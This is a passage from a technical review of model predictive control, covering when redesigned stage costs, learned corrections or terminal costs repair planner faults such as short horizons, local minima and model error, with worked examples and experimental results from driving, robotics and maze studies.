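Learning also requires finite penalties, because an infinite one would make $\delta$ meaningless. Gros and Zanon replace hard limits on the state with large penalties for exceeding them, and they recommend other methods for limits the system must never exceed. Q-learning also doesn't guarantee the best weights. It adjusts them to make the planner's total costs accurate, but a planner with nearly accurate totals can still rank two actions wrongly. Policy-gradient methods avoid that problem by following the slope of the rollout's true cost directly.

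In simulation, Gros and Zanon tuned a planner for an evaporator, a machine that concentrates a liquid by boiling it. The temperature and composition of the feed varied at random, but the model treated them as constant. The tuned planner's cost was about 7% lower than that of a planner whose cost they had derived from the model. The tuned planner kept the concentration further above the minimum for product quality, so random changes caused fewer violations. When they removed the randomness, so that the model was exact, the weights barely changed during learning, as expected if the original tuning was already optimal.

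The learner could also shift the model's predictions by a constant and move the limits on the state, so the 7% does not measure the effect of the cost function alone. In a simpler linear test, Gros and Zanon tried tuning with the model fixed, and the learner improved performance mostly by tightening the limits. It did better when it could change the model too, but the model still did not converge to the real dynamics.

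Later work has mostly kept that freedom. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) treats the theorem as the foundation of the method but notes that practitioners usually adjust the model and constraints as well. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) adjusts the model, the stage cost and the terminal cost of a planner for a walking robot. To avoid solving the planning problem again at every update, it calculates the total cost the planner assigns to actions already recorded from the robot. Reiter and colleagues warn that tuning every part of a planner purely for performance makes it harder to explain, less safe and less adaptable to new tasks, particularly if the tuning can change the model or the constraints.

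### A robot that slows down where its model fails

A robot can also learn a correction without estimating $Q^*$. In *Context-aware Cost Shaping to Reduce the Impact of Model Error* (2020), McKinnon and Schoellig did this with a Clearpath Grizzly, an off-road vehicle that repeatedly drove the same outdoor path. It replanned ten times a second, each time covering the next three seconds in 30 steps. The cost included penalties for departing from the path and from the reference speed.

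The planner stored the stage cost it predicted for each step of each plan. When the robot reached that step, the planner subtracted the prediction from the actual cost. A statistical model then related these errors to the square of the robot's speed at each point on the path, and the planner added the expected error to its stage cost. If driving fast over a bump had repeatedly cost more than predicted, the planner assigned a higher cost to driving fast there in the next plan. If the error had been the same at every speed, the correction would not have favored slower driving.

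The model failed at two places on the 73-metre course, a bumpy stretch and a sharp turn where the robot skidded. McKinnon and Schoellig compared three versions over six runs each. Updating the model alone barely lowered the total cost of a run. Learning the cost correction with a fixed model lowered it within three runs, and doing both lowered it after one. With the correction, the robot slowed down for the bumps and the turn.

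Adding the correction also made the predictions more accurate, because the robot avoided the conditions in which its model was worst. Compared with updating the model alone, adding the correction cut the average error in predicted speed by 50% and in predicted turn rate by 46%.

In another test, the robot sometimes carried 133 kilograms of gravel, which increased the cost errors in the sharp turn. The planner gave more weight to earlier runs whose errors resembled the most recent ones. Once it had data from runs with and without the load, this weighting lowered the cost of the turn compared with weighting all runs equally.

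This evidence comes from a real vehicle, but only one, driven on similar courses. It isn't a direct test of Gros and Zanon's theorem. The correction covers extra costs within the three-second plan but not the value of the plan's final state. The robot also replans before it reaches most of the steps in a plan, so the measured errors reflect replanning as well as the model's errors. McKinnon and Schoellig say the correction did well on its own because the fixed model was already good, and that with a poor initial model the results could be arbitrarily bad.

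### Keeping the cost and choosing the model

The theorem changes the cost to suit the model, but one can also keep the cost and ask what kind of model would make it work. Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, take this approach. Their simpler condition is that, for some constant $\Delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat x')\big] = \Delta \quad\text{for every state } x \text{ and action } u.$$

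The left side is the bracket in Gros and Zanon's correction. If it is constant, the modified cost is the true cost plus $\gamma\Delta$. That adds the same amount to every plan of a given length, so their ranking doesn't change. A planner with the true stage cost and $V^*$ as its terminal cost already takes the best actions in this case.

The condition requires only that the model predict a state with the right value, even if it is the wrong state. The van's map could show the side road ending anywhere in town, as long as reaching the depot from there cost 10.

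The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the planner needs only the right order of actions. If $\hat A$ is the advantage calculated with the model's dynamics, the necessary and sufficient condition is that

$$\alpha\big(A^*(x,u)\big) \;\le\; \hat A(x,u) \;\le\; \beta\big(A^*(x,u)\big)$$

for some strictly increasing functions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that are zero at zero. This forces the two advantages to be zero for exactly the same actions, so the best actions under the model are the best in reality. The van would choose correctly with any map on which the end of the side road was more than 3 from the depot.

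This condition nearly restates the aim, and checking it requires $V^*$, as does computing the modified cost. It also applies directly only to models that predict one step at a time. But it shows which prediction errors matter, and those often differ from the errors engineers minimise when they fit a model.

### Why the best-fitting model can give worse decisions

A common way to fit a model is to minimise its squared prediction error, which makes it predict the average next state. The value of the average state generally differs from the average value of the possible states.

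Suppose an action brings the state to $m$ on average, and chance then adds or subtracts 1 with even odds. The best-fitting model predicts $m$. If $V^*(x) = x^2$, the real average value is

$$\tfrac12(m+1)^2 + \tfrac12(m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1,$$

while the model's is $m^2$. The gap is 1 for every action, so the model meets the condition.

If $V^*(x) = |x|$, the real average value is $|m|$ when $|m| \ge 1$ and 1 otherwise, so the gap is now 1 at $m=0$ and 0 at $m=1$. Suppose one action costs 0.8 and leads to $m=0$, while another costs 0 and leads to $m=1$. The best-fitting model predicts the average next state perfectly, but it gives the actions totals of 0.8 and 1, so the planner chooses the first. The real totals are 1.8 and 1, so the second action is better.

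A deterministic model could get this right by predicting a state of 1 for the first action, because the value of that state is 1, the same as the real average. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a prediction exists under fairly general conditions. The average of $V^*$ over the possible next states lies between its lowest and highest values on those states. If $V^*$ is continuous and the possible states form a single connected range, at least one of them has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that one.

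Anand and colleagues give the example of a battery connected to the electricity grid. Energy costs 2 per unit to buy and earns 1 per unit when sold, and local use and production randomly change the charge by up to 5% of capacity at each step. A charge below empty or above full incurs a heavy penalty. The model predicts only the average charge, so under the model, selling until the battery is exactly empty incurs no penalty. On the real battery, the random changes would then take the charge below empty about half the time. Anand and colleagues computed the best policy for the real battery and for the model, and the two differed significantly.

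In a second version, the cost depends on how far the battery is from half full and how much energy it trades, which puts a kink in the value function at half full. Anand and colleagues looked for models that met the simpler condition at three values of $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.15$, no prediction met the condition in some situations. With $\Delta = 0.10$, the predictions were discontinuous. With $\Delta = 0.11$, the model was continuous and met the condition everywhere, but it was curved, although the real battery's average behaviour is a straight line.

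In both approaches, the answer usually can't be calculated directly, so researchers use reinforcement learning to look for it. Anand and colleagues used it to adjust the model in a simulation of a house in Trondheim with four heat pumps. The planner had to keep the rooms comfortable while minimizing the electricity bill. Its model was the simulated house without the random disturbances, so its one-step predictions were already right on average. Adjusting the model still improved performance by about 9%, averaged over ten training runs and four ten-day test periods. Since the planner looked only 12 hours ahead, the adjusted model may have compensated for this short horizon as well as for the missing disturbances.

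Modifying the cost function leaves the model's forecasts unchanged. Adjusting the model instead keeps the stage cost readable, but the model's predictions are no longer straightforward forecasts. For example, a battery model tuned this way may predict a lower charge than the operator should expect, which would mislead an operator who used it to estimate tomorrow's charge.

In many ordinary problems, the best-fitting model is good enough. Anand and colleagues identify two classes where predicting the average gives at least locally optimal decisions. In the first, the system has smooth dynamics and a quadratic cost, and must stay near a target. In the second, the cost is a quantity such as money or energy, the dynamics and cost are smooth, and the best policy keeps the system in a narrow range of states. In both, $V^*$ curves by about the same amount wherever the system goes, so the gap is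 nearly constant, as in the $x^2$ example. This helps explain why robots that follow set paths do well with imperfect models. The best-fitting model is more likely to lead to poor decisions when the problem has sharp limits, kinked prices or large disturbances.

When data are limited, models that fit equally well can also lead to different decisions, even without randomness. Liu and Jansson (2026), in *The Prediction-to-Decision Gap*, consider a system whose output is $b$ times the previous input, where $b$ is unknown. If the only recorded inputs are zero, every output is zero and any value of $b$ fits. All the models also predict zero output if the input stays at zero. But suppose the planner wants an output of 1 and minimizes the sum of squared output error and squared input. Its best first input is $b/(b^2+1)$, which is 0 for $b=0$, 0.5 for $b=1$ and 0.4 for $b=2$.

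They also give the reverse case, in which the models that fit the data predict different outputs but all lead to the same first input. More data would then improve the predictions without changing the controller's next input. These results concern a single decision, not performance over a whole task. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) gives a related condition for worst-case planning. A planner that treats its forecasts as correct is already optimal in the worst case if the forecast errors are calibrated in the direction that affects the utility of its own plan, even if the forecasts are unreliable in other ways.

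## Which planner faults a redesigned cost repairs

In theory, some cost function would repair almost any planner, but writing it down requires already knowing the solution to the planning problem. Experiments are needed to find out which faults a simple cost with a handful of weights can repair, and how much. Jain and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a separate driving scenario for each of three faults.

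### Three scenarios on a simulated motorway

The planner's car shared a simulated motorway with one other car, and the planner looked 5 steps ahead in tasks of 15 or 20 steps. It improved each plan by repeatedly changing all the actions slightly in the direction that lowered the total cost, until no small change helped. It usually had three different starting plans.

The surrogates differed from the true cost only in the weights on a few features. The search tried 85 sets of weights and scored each by the true cost of its rollout.

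| Planner's fault | Driving with the true cost | Driving with the surrogate | Fall in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Slows down behind a slower car and stays in its lane | Changes lane | 86% |
| Search stuck in a local minimum | Fails to slow down and merge to the right | Slows down and merges | 24% |
| Later observations ignored | Slows down and picks a lane arbitrarily | Keeps its speed and takes whichever lane becomes free | 49% |

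These percentages don't show which fault a surrogate repairs best. In the earlier example of a truck that turns off at an unknown time, the surrogate also cut the average cost by 24%, which was five sixths of the available improvement. The 24% fall in the merging scenario could be a partial repair or a nearly complete one. The faults also overlap, because the planner looked only 5 steps ahead in every scenario, so some of the 49% may come from correcting myopia.

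### The short horizon

In the lane-change scenario, the five-step plan left out most of the benefit of overtaking. A surrogate cost can compensate by penalizing slow driving more or closeness to the lane line less.

Lengthening the horizon and changing nothing else is a cleaner way to measure how much damage a short horizon does. Zhang (2026) did this in *ZipDrift* with a simulated miniature race car coming up behind a slower one on a straight track. Each run's score was the distance covered, as a share of the maximum, minus 1 for a crash. With a hand-tuned cost and a plan of 5 steps, or 0.15 seconds, the car crashed in 28% of 1,000 random situations and scored 0.50 on average. With the same cost and a plan of 30 steps, it never crashed and scored 0.985, which shows that the cost function was good enough and the short horizon was at fault.

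Zhang then kept the 5-step plan and corrected the cost. The correction adjusted the reward for progress and added a pull to the left or right, so that the car began moving over before the slower car came within the plan. One neural network proposed eight corrections for each situation and another picked one. The car now crashed in 0.74% of runs and scored 0.972. In a simpler version with 200 situations, the 5-step planner with the best of 41 strengths of sideways pull had no crashes and matched the 30-step planner's average score.

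The pull had to suit the situation, though. A pull that takes the car safely past one opponent can steer it into another, and in 93.5% of situations at least one of the 41 pulls caused a crash. Averaging good pulls doesn't help when the car can pass on either side, because the average of one to the left and one to the right may send it straight into the car ahead.

*ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) compares a constant cost correction with one that depends on the situation. Both are meant to make a short-horizon planner imitate a long-horizon one, here in racing a simulated car round a track with bends.

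| Planner | Average lap time |
|---|---|
| 5 steps, hand-tuned cost | 9.10 s |
| 5 steps, constant correction | 8.85 s |
| 5 steps, correction based on the car's state and the bends ahead | 8.44 s |
| 18 steps, hand-tuned cost | 8.36 s |

The constant correction closed about a third of the gap between the two horizons, and the one that accounted for the bends closed about nine tenths. When the short plan had 10 steps, the constant correction did not help (8.58 seconds, compared with 8.56 without it). A constant correction tuned for lap time instead of imitation might have done better, but no constant correction can prepare a car for both left-hand and right-hand bends. Jain and colleagues could use constant weights in the lane-change scenario because what lay beyond the horizon was always the same slow car.

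Both racing studies are good evidence that a redesigned cost can make up for a short horizon. They are only indirect evidence about true costs, because the losing cost in each study was hand-tuned and did not state what the designer wanted.

### A search stuck in a local minimum

In the earlier worked examples, the planner's summed cost ranked the plans wrongly. A gradient-based planner can fail even when its summed cost ranks them correctly.

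Suppose a car has to move into the right-hand lane, but another car is alongside. Let $y$ be how far it has moved over, from 0 to 1, and $g$ how far it has dropped back, from 0 (alongside) to 1 (clear of the other car). In this invented example, the cost of a plan is

$$4(1-y) + 2g + 6y(1-g).$$

Staying out of the right-hand lane has a cost of 4, and moving over while the other car is still there has a cost of 6. Slowing down enough to drop back and then merging has a cost of 2, all of it for slowing down, so the planner correctly favours that option.

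The search, however, starts from the plan of carrying straight on, where $y$ and $g$ are both 0. The slopes of the cost are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y} = -4 + 6(1-g) = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial g} = 2 - 6y = 2.$$

Moving over a little raises the cost because the car gets closer to its neighbour. Slowing down a little also raises it, because the car loses speed and is not yet close enough to its neighbour to benefit. Each half of the manoeuvre raises the cost without the other half, so the search stops where it started, at a cost of 4.

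The redesigned cost raises the penalty for being out of the lane from 4 to 5.5 and lowers the penalty for crowding the other car from 6 to 5. The slope for moving over becomes $-5.5 + 5 = -0.5$, so the search shifts the plan to the right. The slope for dropping back is now $2 - 5y$, which turns negative once $y$ passes 0.4, so the plan then drops back as well. That makes moving over even more attractive, and the search ends at $y = g = 1$, a plan whose true cost is 2. The car never drives the awkward intermediate plans, which are only steps in the calculation.

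The best plan is the same under both costs, and the surrogate only lets the search reach it. In other situations, the surrogate can lead to a worse plan. If a third car close behind raised the cost of dropping back from 2 to 5.5, the best plan would be to stay put, at a true cost of 4. Under the surrogate, the search would still move the plan to the right, but the slope for dropping back, $5.5 - 5y$, would never become negative, so the car would move in beside its neighbour at a true cost of 6.

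In the merging scenario of Jain and colleagues, the planner's car started to the left of the other car and had to reach the right-hand lane. With the surrogate, it did so from the same starting plan that had failed under the true cost. But the planner had only one starting plan here instead of the usual three, and adding starting plans is the ordinary remedy for this fault. In the invented example, a second search from $y = g = 0.8$ would have slopes of −2.8 in both directions and would find the merge with the true cost. A surrogate that makes one search enough is still useful, because three searches take about three times as much computation. However, the 24% is an improvement over a planner without the extra starting plans that usually protect against this fault.

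Some local minima do little harm. In Zhang's overtaking task, the 30-step planner had two separate solutions in 91% of situations, one passing on the left and one on the right. In about half of those cases, their costs differed by less than 0.5%, so a planner stuck in the worse one lost almost nothing.

### Later observations and wind

In the third scenario, as in the traffic-island example, slowing down looked best because the plan had to choose a lane in advance. A surrogate cost can change which plan looks best by penalizing slowing down more or being between lanes less.

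Such a surrogate helps only if the other driver's choice becomes clear in time. It did in this scenario, so the 49% comes from a case where waiting was right.

To test model error, Jain and colleagues repeated all three scenarios with a small random force on the car to represent a crosswind, which the planner's model did not include. A new search in each windy scenario found a surrogate that beat the true cost, and these surrogates performed about as well as the ones for still air. The paper shows these results in a chart, without percentages.

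This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each scenario still contained its original fault, so a surrogate could beat the true cost by repairing that fault without doing anything about the wind. Replanning from a measured position at every step also corrects much of the effect of a small random push. Random gusts that average out leave no fixed error to cancel, unlike the steady crosswind in the earlier example, so a redesigned cost can only keep the car further from places where a gust would add a lot to the true cost. The off-road robot of McKinnon and Schoellig, which learned to slow down where its model failed, is better evidence that a redesigned cost can deal with model error.

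### What the driving tests can establish

Jain and colleagues trained and tested each of these surrogates on the same initial state. Some improvement on that state was therefore to be expected. The sizes are informative, because they show that reweighting a few features was enough to change the car's manoeuvre. With so few weights, a surrogate can't encode a whole drive, but it can fit the timing of one particular overtaking move. (They tried surrogates on unseen starting positions separately.)

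The search also used information that the planner with the true cost lacked. It scored candidates by running them in the true dynamics, so the scores reflected the wind and whatever happened after the fifth step. The comparison is therefore between a planner tuned on 85 test drives and one with no tuning. A designer could have used the same drives to estimate the wind or tune a terminal cost. Jain and colleagues also made a comparison with a tuned terminal cost.

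On the other hand, the test drives needed little simulation. At one run per candidate, 85 runs of 15 or 20 steps come to 1,275 or 1,700 simulated steps. Hamze and colleagues needed millions of steps to learn a terminal cost for their truck, though that cost had to cover a range of traffic.

These results all come from one simulator, with cars that followed simple rules, so they don't show how often real planners have these faults or how large the gains would be on a road.

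### Robots that insert pegs

Outside driving, *Learning from the Hindsight Plan* (2016) had already changed a planner's cost to make up for a short horizon, including on a real robot. Its planner looked 10 steps, or half a second, ahead and tried to bring points on a robot's hand to their target positions. After each attempt, a second calculation replanned the same run, using a longer horizon and the model learned during that run. A neural network then shifted the short-horizon planner's target so that its actions came closer to those in this hindsight plan.

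The real robot was a PR2, which had to put a wooden peg into a hole in a plate. With the original cost, the robot moved straight towards the hole, bumped into the plate and slid along it to the opening. After three rounds of learning, it went directly to the hole and inserted the peg faster and more precisely. The measure of success was distance from the target, which is nearly the same as the original cost, so this is close to a case of a surrogate beating the true cost. However, the averages cover only five runs of each controller, and the surrogate made up for an inaccurate model as well as a short horizon.

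In a simulated version, the peg was oblong and had to be turned the right way, but the original cost had no term for its orientation. The robot failed unless its movements were randomly varied, in which case it sometimes turned the peg correctly by luck and succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. After six rounds of learning from such attempts, it succeeded in 8 of 10, and it also succeeded with the random variation switched off. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the improvement, but the success without random variation shows that the new cost had retained something the robot first found by chance. The original planner solved its simplified problem exactly, so it was not stuck in the same sense as the merging car. It failed because of the simplification and the short horizon.

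### Walking and kicking with 700 muscles

Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning*, studied the same problem in a simulated human body with 700 muscles. In each round, their planner predicted the results of 64 target postures over 0.3 seconds and chose a posture by giving more weight to those with lower costs. A separate controller turned the posture into muscle signals. The planner used the simulator itself as its model, so any gain from a new cost had to come from compensating for the other limits, such as the short horizon and the small number of postures tried.

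The walking cost was a weighted sum of terms for height, balance, upright posture, speed and so on, with weights set by hand. Bayesian optimisation of the weights raised the human's walking speed from 0.79 to 1.24 metres per second. Starting from the same cost, it raised a simulated ostrich's speed from 0.90 to 2.08 metres per second.

The tuning changed only the weights on the cost's terms, so it accounts for the higher speeds. But the hand-set weights were not a true cost in the sense used here. The speed term penalized any difference from a target of 1 metre per second. If the target stayed there, the human went from 0.21 metres per second below it before tuning to 0.24 above it afterwards, and the ostrich went from 0.10 below to 1.08 above. The original cost did not reward speeds above the target, so these results don't show a planner doing better by the measure it started with.

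The soccer kick is closer to the problem that Jain and colleagues posed. The simulated human had to follow a reference movement, and performance was measured by the squared position errors of its body parts. The search adjusted the weight of each part's error in the planner's cost. After trying 100 sets of weights, which took about five hours, the search had substantially reduced the error, and the simulated human could kick the ball. The comparison was again with hand-set initial weights, not with a planner that minimised the measure itself.

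Even without the tuning, the simulated human could stand, walk and climb stairs using the hand-set costs. Wei and colleagues tested whether the planner's posture sampling and the muscle controller mattered to their method, but they did not test the tuning.

Other engineers tune planners in the same way. *PRISM* (2026) describes tuning a two-armed robot's cost weights by scoring each candidate set on a full episode. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) did use an explicit evaluation cost, and the tuned weights differed from it. For balancing a pole on a cart, the evaluation cost weighted the cart's position at 20 and the pole's angle at 200. With the angle's weight held at 200, tuning raised the position's weight to about 53.

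That difference alone doesn't show that the evaluation cost would have done worse, because quite different weights can produce almost the same behaviour. The search also chose the planning horizon, and every candidate penalised changes in the force on the cart. The evaluation cost has no such penalty, so it was never a candidate, and Schulte and colleagues report no comparison with a planner that used it.

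## Whether a terminal cost can do everything a redesigned cost can

Several of the redesigned costs in these experiments made up for a short horizon, which an accurate terminal cost would also have done. A terminal cost changes only the charge at the end of a plan, while a redesigned cost can change the charge at any step. The main dispute between repairing the planner and redesigning its cost is whether this extra freedom achieves anything. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compared the two directly. (A leaf-evaluation heuristic is a terminal value for a planner that searches a tree of possible futures, whose last states are the leaves.)

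### Writing a terminal cost as a stage cost

A designer can turn any terminal cost $\Phi$ into a change to the stage cost. If $x'$ is the next state, the new stage cost is

$$C_\Phi(x,u) = C(x,u) + \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x).$$

Each step pays the $\Phi$ of the state it enters and gets back the $\Phi$ of the state it leaves. Over a plan of $K$ steps, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i C_\Phi(x_i,u_i) = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i C(x_i,u_i) + \gamma^K\Phi(x_K) - \Phi(x_0).$$

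In this telescoping sum, the $\Phi$ of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. That leaves the terminal cost and $\Phi(x_0)$, and $\Phi(x_0)$ cannot affect the choice because it is the same for every plan from the current state.

In the slow-truck example, the terminal cost was 3 behind the truck and 0 on the clear road. The new stage cost is $1+3-3=1$ for staying behind the truck and $3+0-3=0$ for changing lane.

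| Two-step plan | True cost plus terminal cost | New stage cost alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Stay, change lane | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Change lane, drive on | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The totals in each row differ by 3, so both planners change lane at once.

In reinforcement learning, adding a term of this form to the reward is called *potential-based reward shaping*, and $\Phi$ is the *potential*. Designers use it to give a learning agent hints. If a robot gets a bonus every time it enters a room, it may keep walking in and out to collect more bonuses. With a potential, the robot loses the bonus when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this shaping never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change guarantees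 this without further assumptions about the task.

That guarantee is for an agent with an infinite horizon. With discounting and a bounded potential, the end term $\gamma^K\Phi(x_K)$ goes to zero as $K$ grows. Training runs are finite, so some of the term remains in practice, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats this remainder as a source of bias. For a short-horizon planner, the end term is the terminal cost, and all of the benefit comes from it.

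Every terminal cost therefore has an equivalent among redesigned costs. This equivalence assumes that the redesigned cost can be any function, but designers search much smaller families. For example, a surrogate cost for a car with a few weights on fixed features usually cannot reproduce a terminal cost learned by a neural network.

### What a terminal cost cannot express

The reverse is false, and Sorg and colleagues prove it with two short paths. Both start in state $s_1$ and end in $s_3$, one by way of $s_2$ and the other by way of $s_4$, with the same two actions. Both have a true cost of 0. Adding a terminal cost gives each a total of $\gamma^2\Phi(s_3)$, so the planner is indifferent between them whatever $\Phi$ is. A general stage cost $C'$ gives them the totals

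$$C'(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma\,C'(s_2,a_2,s_3) \quad\text{and}\quad C'(s_1,a_1,s_4)+\gamma\,C'(s_4,a_2,s_3),$$

which can differ. A redesigned cost can therefore depend on the route as well as the destination.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) calls a reward *finitely conservative* if any two paths with the same start, end and length earn the same total. Under certain assumptions about how the states connect, these are exactly the rewards that potential shaping can produce. A designer can check whether a terminal cost could replace a surrogate by subtracting the true cost from the surrogate and seeing whether the total of the difference depends on the path taken between the same start and end in the same number of steps.

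No terminal cost can reproduce the truck surrogate's totals. The plans "stay, change lane" and "change lane, drive on" both end on the clear road, but the surrogate adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second. The terminal cost of 3 still led to decisions at least as good as the surrogate's, so being able to express more preferences is not an advantage in itself. In the two-path proof, the designer also has no reason to prefer either route. A preference between them helps only if the planner evaluates one of them incorrectly, for example because its model is wrong about $s_2$.

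Some surrogates that look like changes to the stage cost are really terminal costs. In the crosswind example, the planner looked one step ahead, and the best surrogate used $(x'+2)^2$ as the cost of the next position instead of $x'^2$. The difference, $4x'+4$, depends only on where the plan ends, so adding a terminal cost of $4x'$ to the true cost would have produced the same steering and the same cost of 1 per step. Using the windless model's value function as the terminal cost resulted in a cost of 3.62 per step.

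Similarly, in the traffic-island example, slowing down looked best at a cost of 3 because the planner overestimated the cost of straddling the line as 3.5. Slowing down leaves the car further back than the other plans do. A terminal cost of 1 for ending that far back would raise the total for slowing down to 4, and the car would straddle the line instead. The value function doesn't justify this terminal cost, because the task is over by then and the function is 0 everywhere.

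Sorg and colleagues distinguish the value function from the *optimal* leaf-evaluation heuristic, which is the terminal function that gives the best results for a particular planner. The best redesigned reward does at least as well as the best terminal function, because any terminal function can be written as a redesigned reward. The best terminal function in turn does at least as well as the value function, which is one of the possible terminal functions. A terminal function tuned this way has the same drawback as a surrogate, because it has no correct value that an engineer could check against the Bellman equation.

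### When the extra freedom helps

Whether the three differ depends on the planner's faults. Sorg and colleagues go through three planners, each with one more fault than the last.

*Full finite-horizon planning* builds a tree of every possible outcome up to a fixed depth, with exact probabilities, and chooses the best action at every branch. Its only source of error is the short horizon. The Bellman equation implies that adding the value function at the end of the horizon corrects this error exactly, so no redesigned reward can do better.

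*Sparse Sampling* draws a few random outcomes for each action instead of listing them all, which makes its estimates noisy. The noise also biases them upward, because the planner takes the highest estimate at each branch. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher of the two is 1 three times out of four, so the planner's estimate averages 0.5. These errors arise at every level of the tree and accumulate with depth. The value function describes what happens beyond the leaves and has little to do with these errors.

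*UCT*, a widely used method for games, saves more computation by simulating a limited number of complete paths and concentrating on the promising ones. It scores an action by averaging all the paths that began with it, including early ones that included bad choices later on. Suppose the best route passes a pit and is worth 1, but 30 of the 100 simulated paths that start along it fall in and score 0. The average is then 0.7, so UCT prefers a safe detour worth 0.8. A redesigned reward can add a bonus for the steps beside the pit, while a terminal value can only adjust the states where the simulated paths end.

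If the planner's only fault is a short horizon, the ideal terminal cost is enough. If it also makes errors within the horizon, a redesigned reward can do better. Jain and colleagues argue the same for cars, saying that a value function may not help when the planner gets stuck in local minima, ignores that it will replan, or uses a wrong model. But a redesigned reward is not always necessary for such faults, since a tuned terminal cost was enough in the crosswind and traffic-island examples.

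### The Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues tested this in a maze on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner, earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner, and then returns to the start. Eight squares are pits, which also send it back to the start. In the noisy version, a fifth of moves fail and take the agent sideways. Each trial used a new random maze, and the agent learned its dynamics by counting the outcomes of its moves.

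They compared four ways of guiding the planner:

- a general reward, with an adjustable number for each combination of square, action and next square
- a terminal value with one adjustable number per square, tuned by the same gradient method as the general reward
- a terminal value learned with SARSA, a standard method for estimating values from experience
- the exact value function

In the noisy maze, the planner was Sparse Sampling with two sampled outcomes per action, at depths of 1 to 4. Over 100 trials, the general rewards did best at every depth and came close to optimal play. The terminal values from SARSA came next, and those tuned by gradient came last. Deeper planning helped with the true reward and no terminal value, but planning one step ahead beat planning three steps ahead with the exact value function.

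Deeper search made the terminal value less effective because it added errors above the leaves. A one-step tree has 8 sampled outcomes (four actions with two outcomes each), and the exact value function gives the right value for each. A three-step tree has 512, and the planner must combine them through two more rounds of picking the action with the highest noisy estimate. The value function already accounted for everything beyond the first step, so the extra search added noise but no new information.

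Another experiment tested UCT's averaging problem separately, with no failed moves and 100 simulated paths per decision, at depths of 1 to 15. The general rewards again came close to optimal play at every depth. The tuned terminal value did better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5 it also beat the exact value function, so the terminal cost that is ideal in theory is not always the best one for a real planner.

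These results show that the value function can fall short, but they are weaker evidence about the best possible terminal cost. In the noisy maze, the terminal values tuned by gradient did worse than those from SARSA, so the gradient search had not found the best ones. The general reward also had far more numbers to adjust, up to about 300 compared with 25. With a table that large, the designer can nearly write down the right move for each square, as in the foraging experiments, where a full reward table compensated for the limitations of almost any planner. Sorg's thesis reports that redesigned rewards also beat terminal values in Othello.

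In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) later trained a neural network instead of using a table. The network took the last four screens of an Atari game as input and added a bonus to the reward for each action. The game's score remained the true reward. Their planner, UCT, simulated 100 paths of 100 frames each, and the bonus significantly improved its average score in 18 of 25 games.

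Computing the bonus took time that the planner could have spent searching, but in 15 of those 18 games the bonus also beat UCT with twice the depth or twice the number of paths. In Q\*bert, where the player can fall off a pyramid but loses the life only many steps later, the bonus raised the average score from 2,706 to 47,599, while doubling the depth raised it only to 6,444. The network had learned to penalise moves that led off the edge. A terminal value might have learned the same thing, but Guo and colleagues did not test one.

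### A learned terminal cost on the simulated motorway

Jain and colleagues tested a learned terminal cost in the scenario where the car should overtake a slower one. They learned it with POLO, an existing method that combines planning with value learning. The table scales the true rollout costs so that the original planner's is 100.

| Planner minimises | True cost of the rollout |
|---|---|
| True cost | 100 |
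| True cost plus learned terminal cost | 40 |
| Surrogate plus learned terminal cost | 20 |
| Surrogate alone | 14 |

The learned terminal cost alone cut the true cost by 60%, the surrogate alone cut it by 86%, and the two together cut it by 80%. Adding the surrogate therefore helped a planner that already had the learned terminal cost, but adding the terminal cost did not help a planner that already had the surrogate. These results only partly support Jain and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods complement each other.

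The example of the truck that turns off at an unknown time suggests why combining a redesigned cost with a terminal cost can hurt. With the exact terminal cost alone, the planner had an average cost of 2.50, which is optimal. If it also uses a cost of 2 per step behind the truck, it changes lane when the truck is about to leave after two steps, and the average rises to 2.67. Both changes correct the same fault, so together they overcorrect. Jain and colleagues seem to have combined a surrogate and a terminal cost that they had found separately, without retuning either.

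The result is also weak evidence about the limits of terminal costs. The planner's main fault in this scenario was its short horizon, which the exact value function should in theory have mostly corrected. The terminal cost probably fell short because it was learned. As Jain and colleagues point out, a learned terminal cost is never perfect, which leaves room for a surrogate to improve on it. The surrogate also had an advantage because the search had tuned it on the same starting state used for the test. The merging and lane-choice scenarios would have tested the dividing line better because the planner's other faults mattered more there, but Jain and colleagues report no terminal-cost comparison for them.

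### Stalling with perfect predictions

LeWorldModel, the image-predicting system in Singh's experiments, scores plans using only a terminal cost, the squared distance between the encoded image it predicts at the end of the plan and the encoded image of the goal. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that a planner with this kind of cost can stay still forever, even if its predictions are perfect and its search always finds the best plan.

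Their proof uses a curve. The state is a point $(s, s^2)$ on a parabola, and the goal is the point at $s=2$, which is $(2,4)$. Each action raises $s$ by between 0 and 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead, so a plan can raise $s$ by up to 5/8. The squared distance to the goal is

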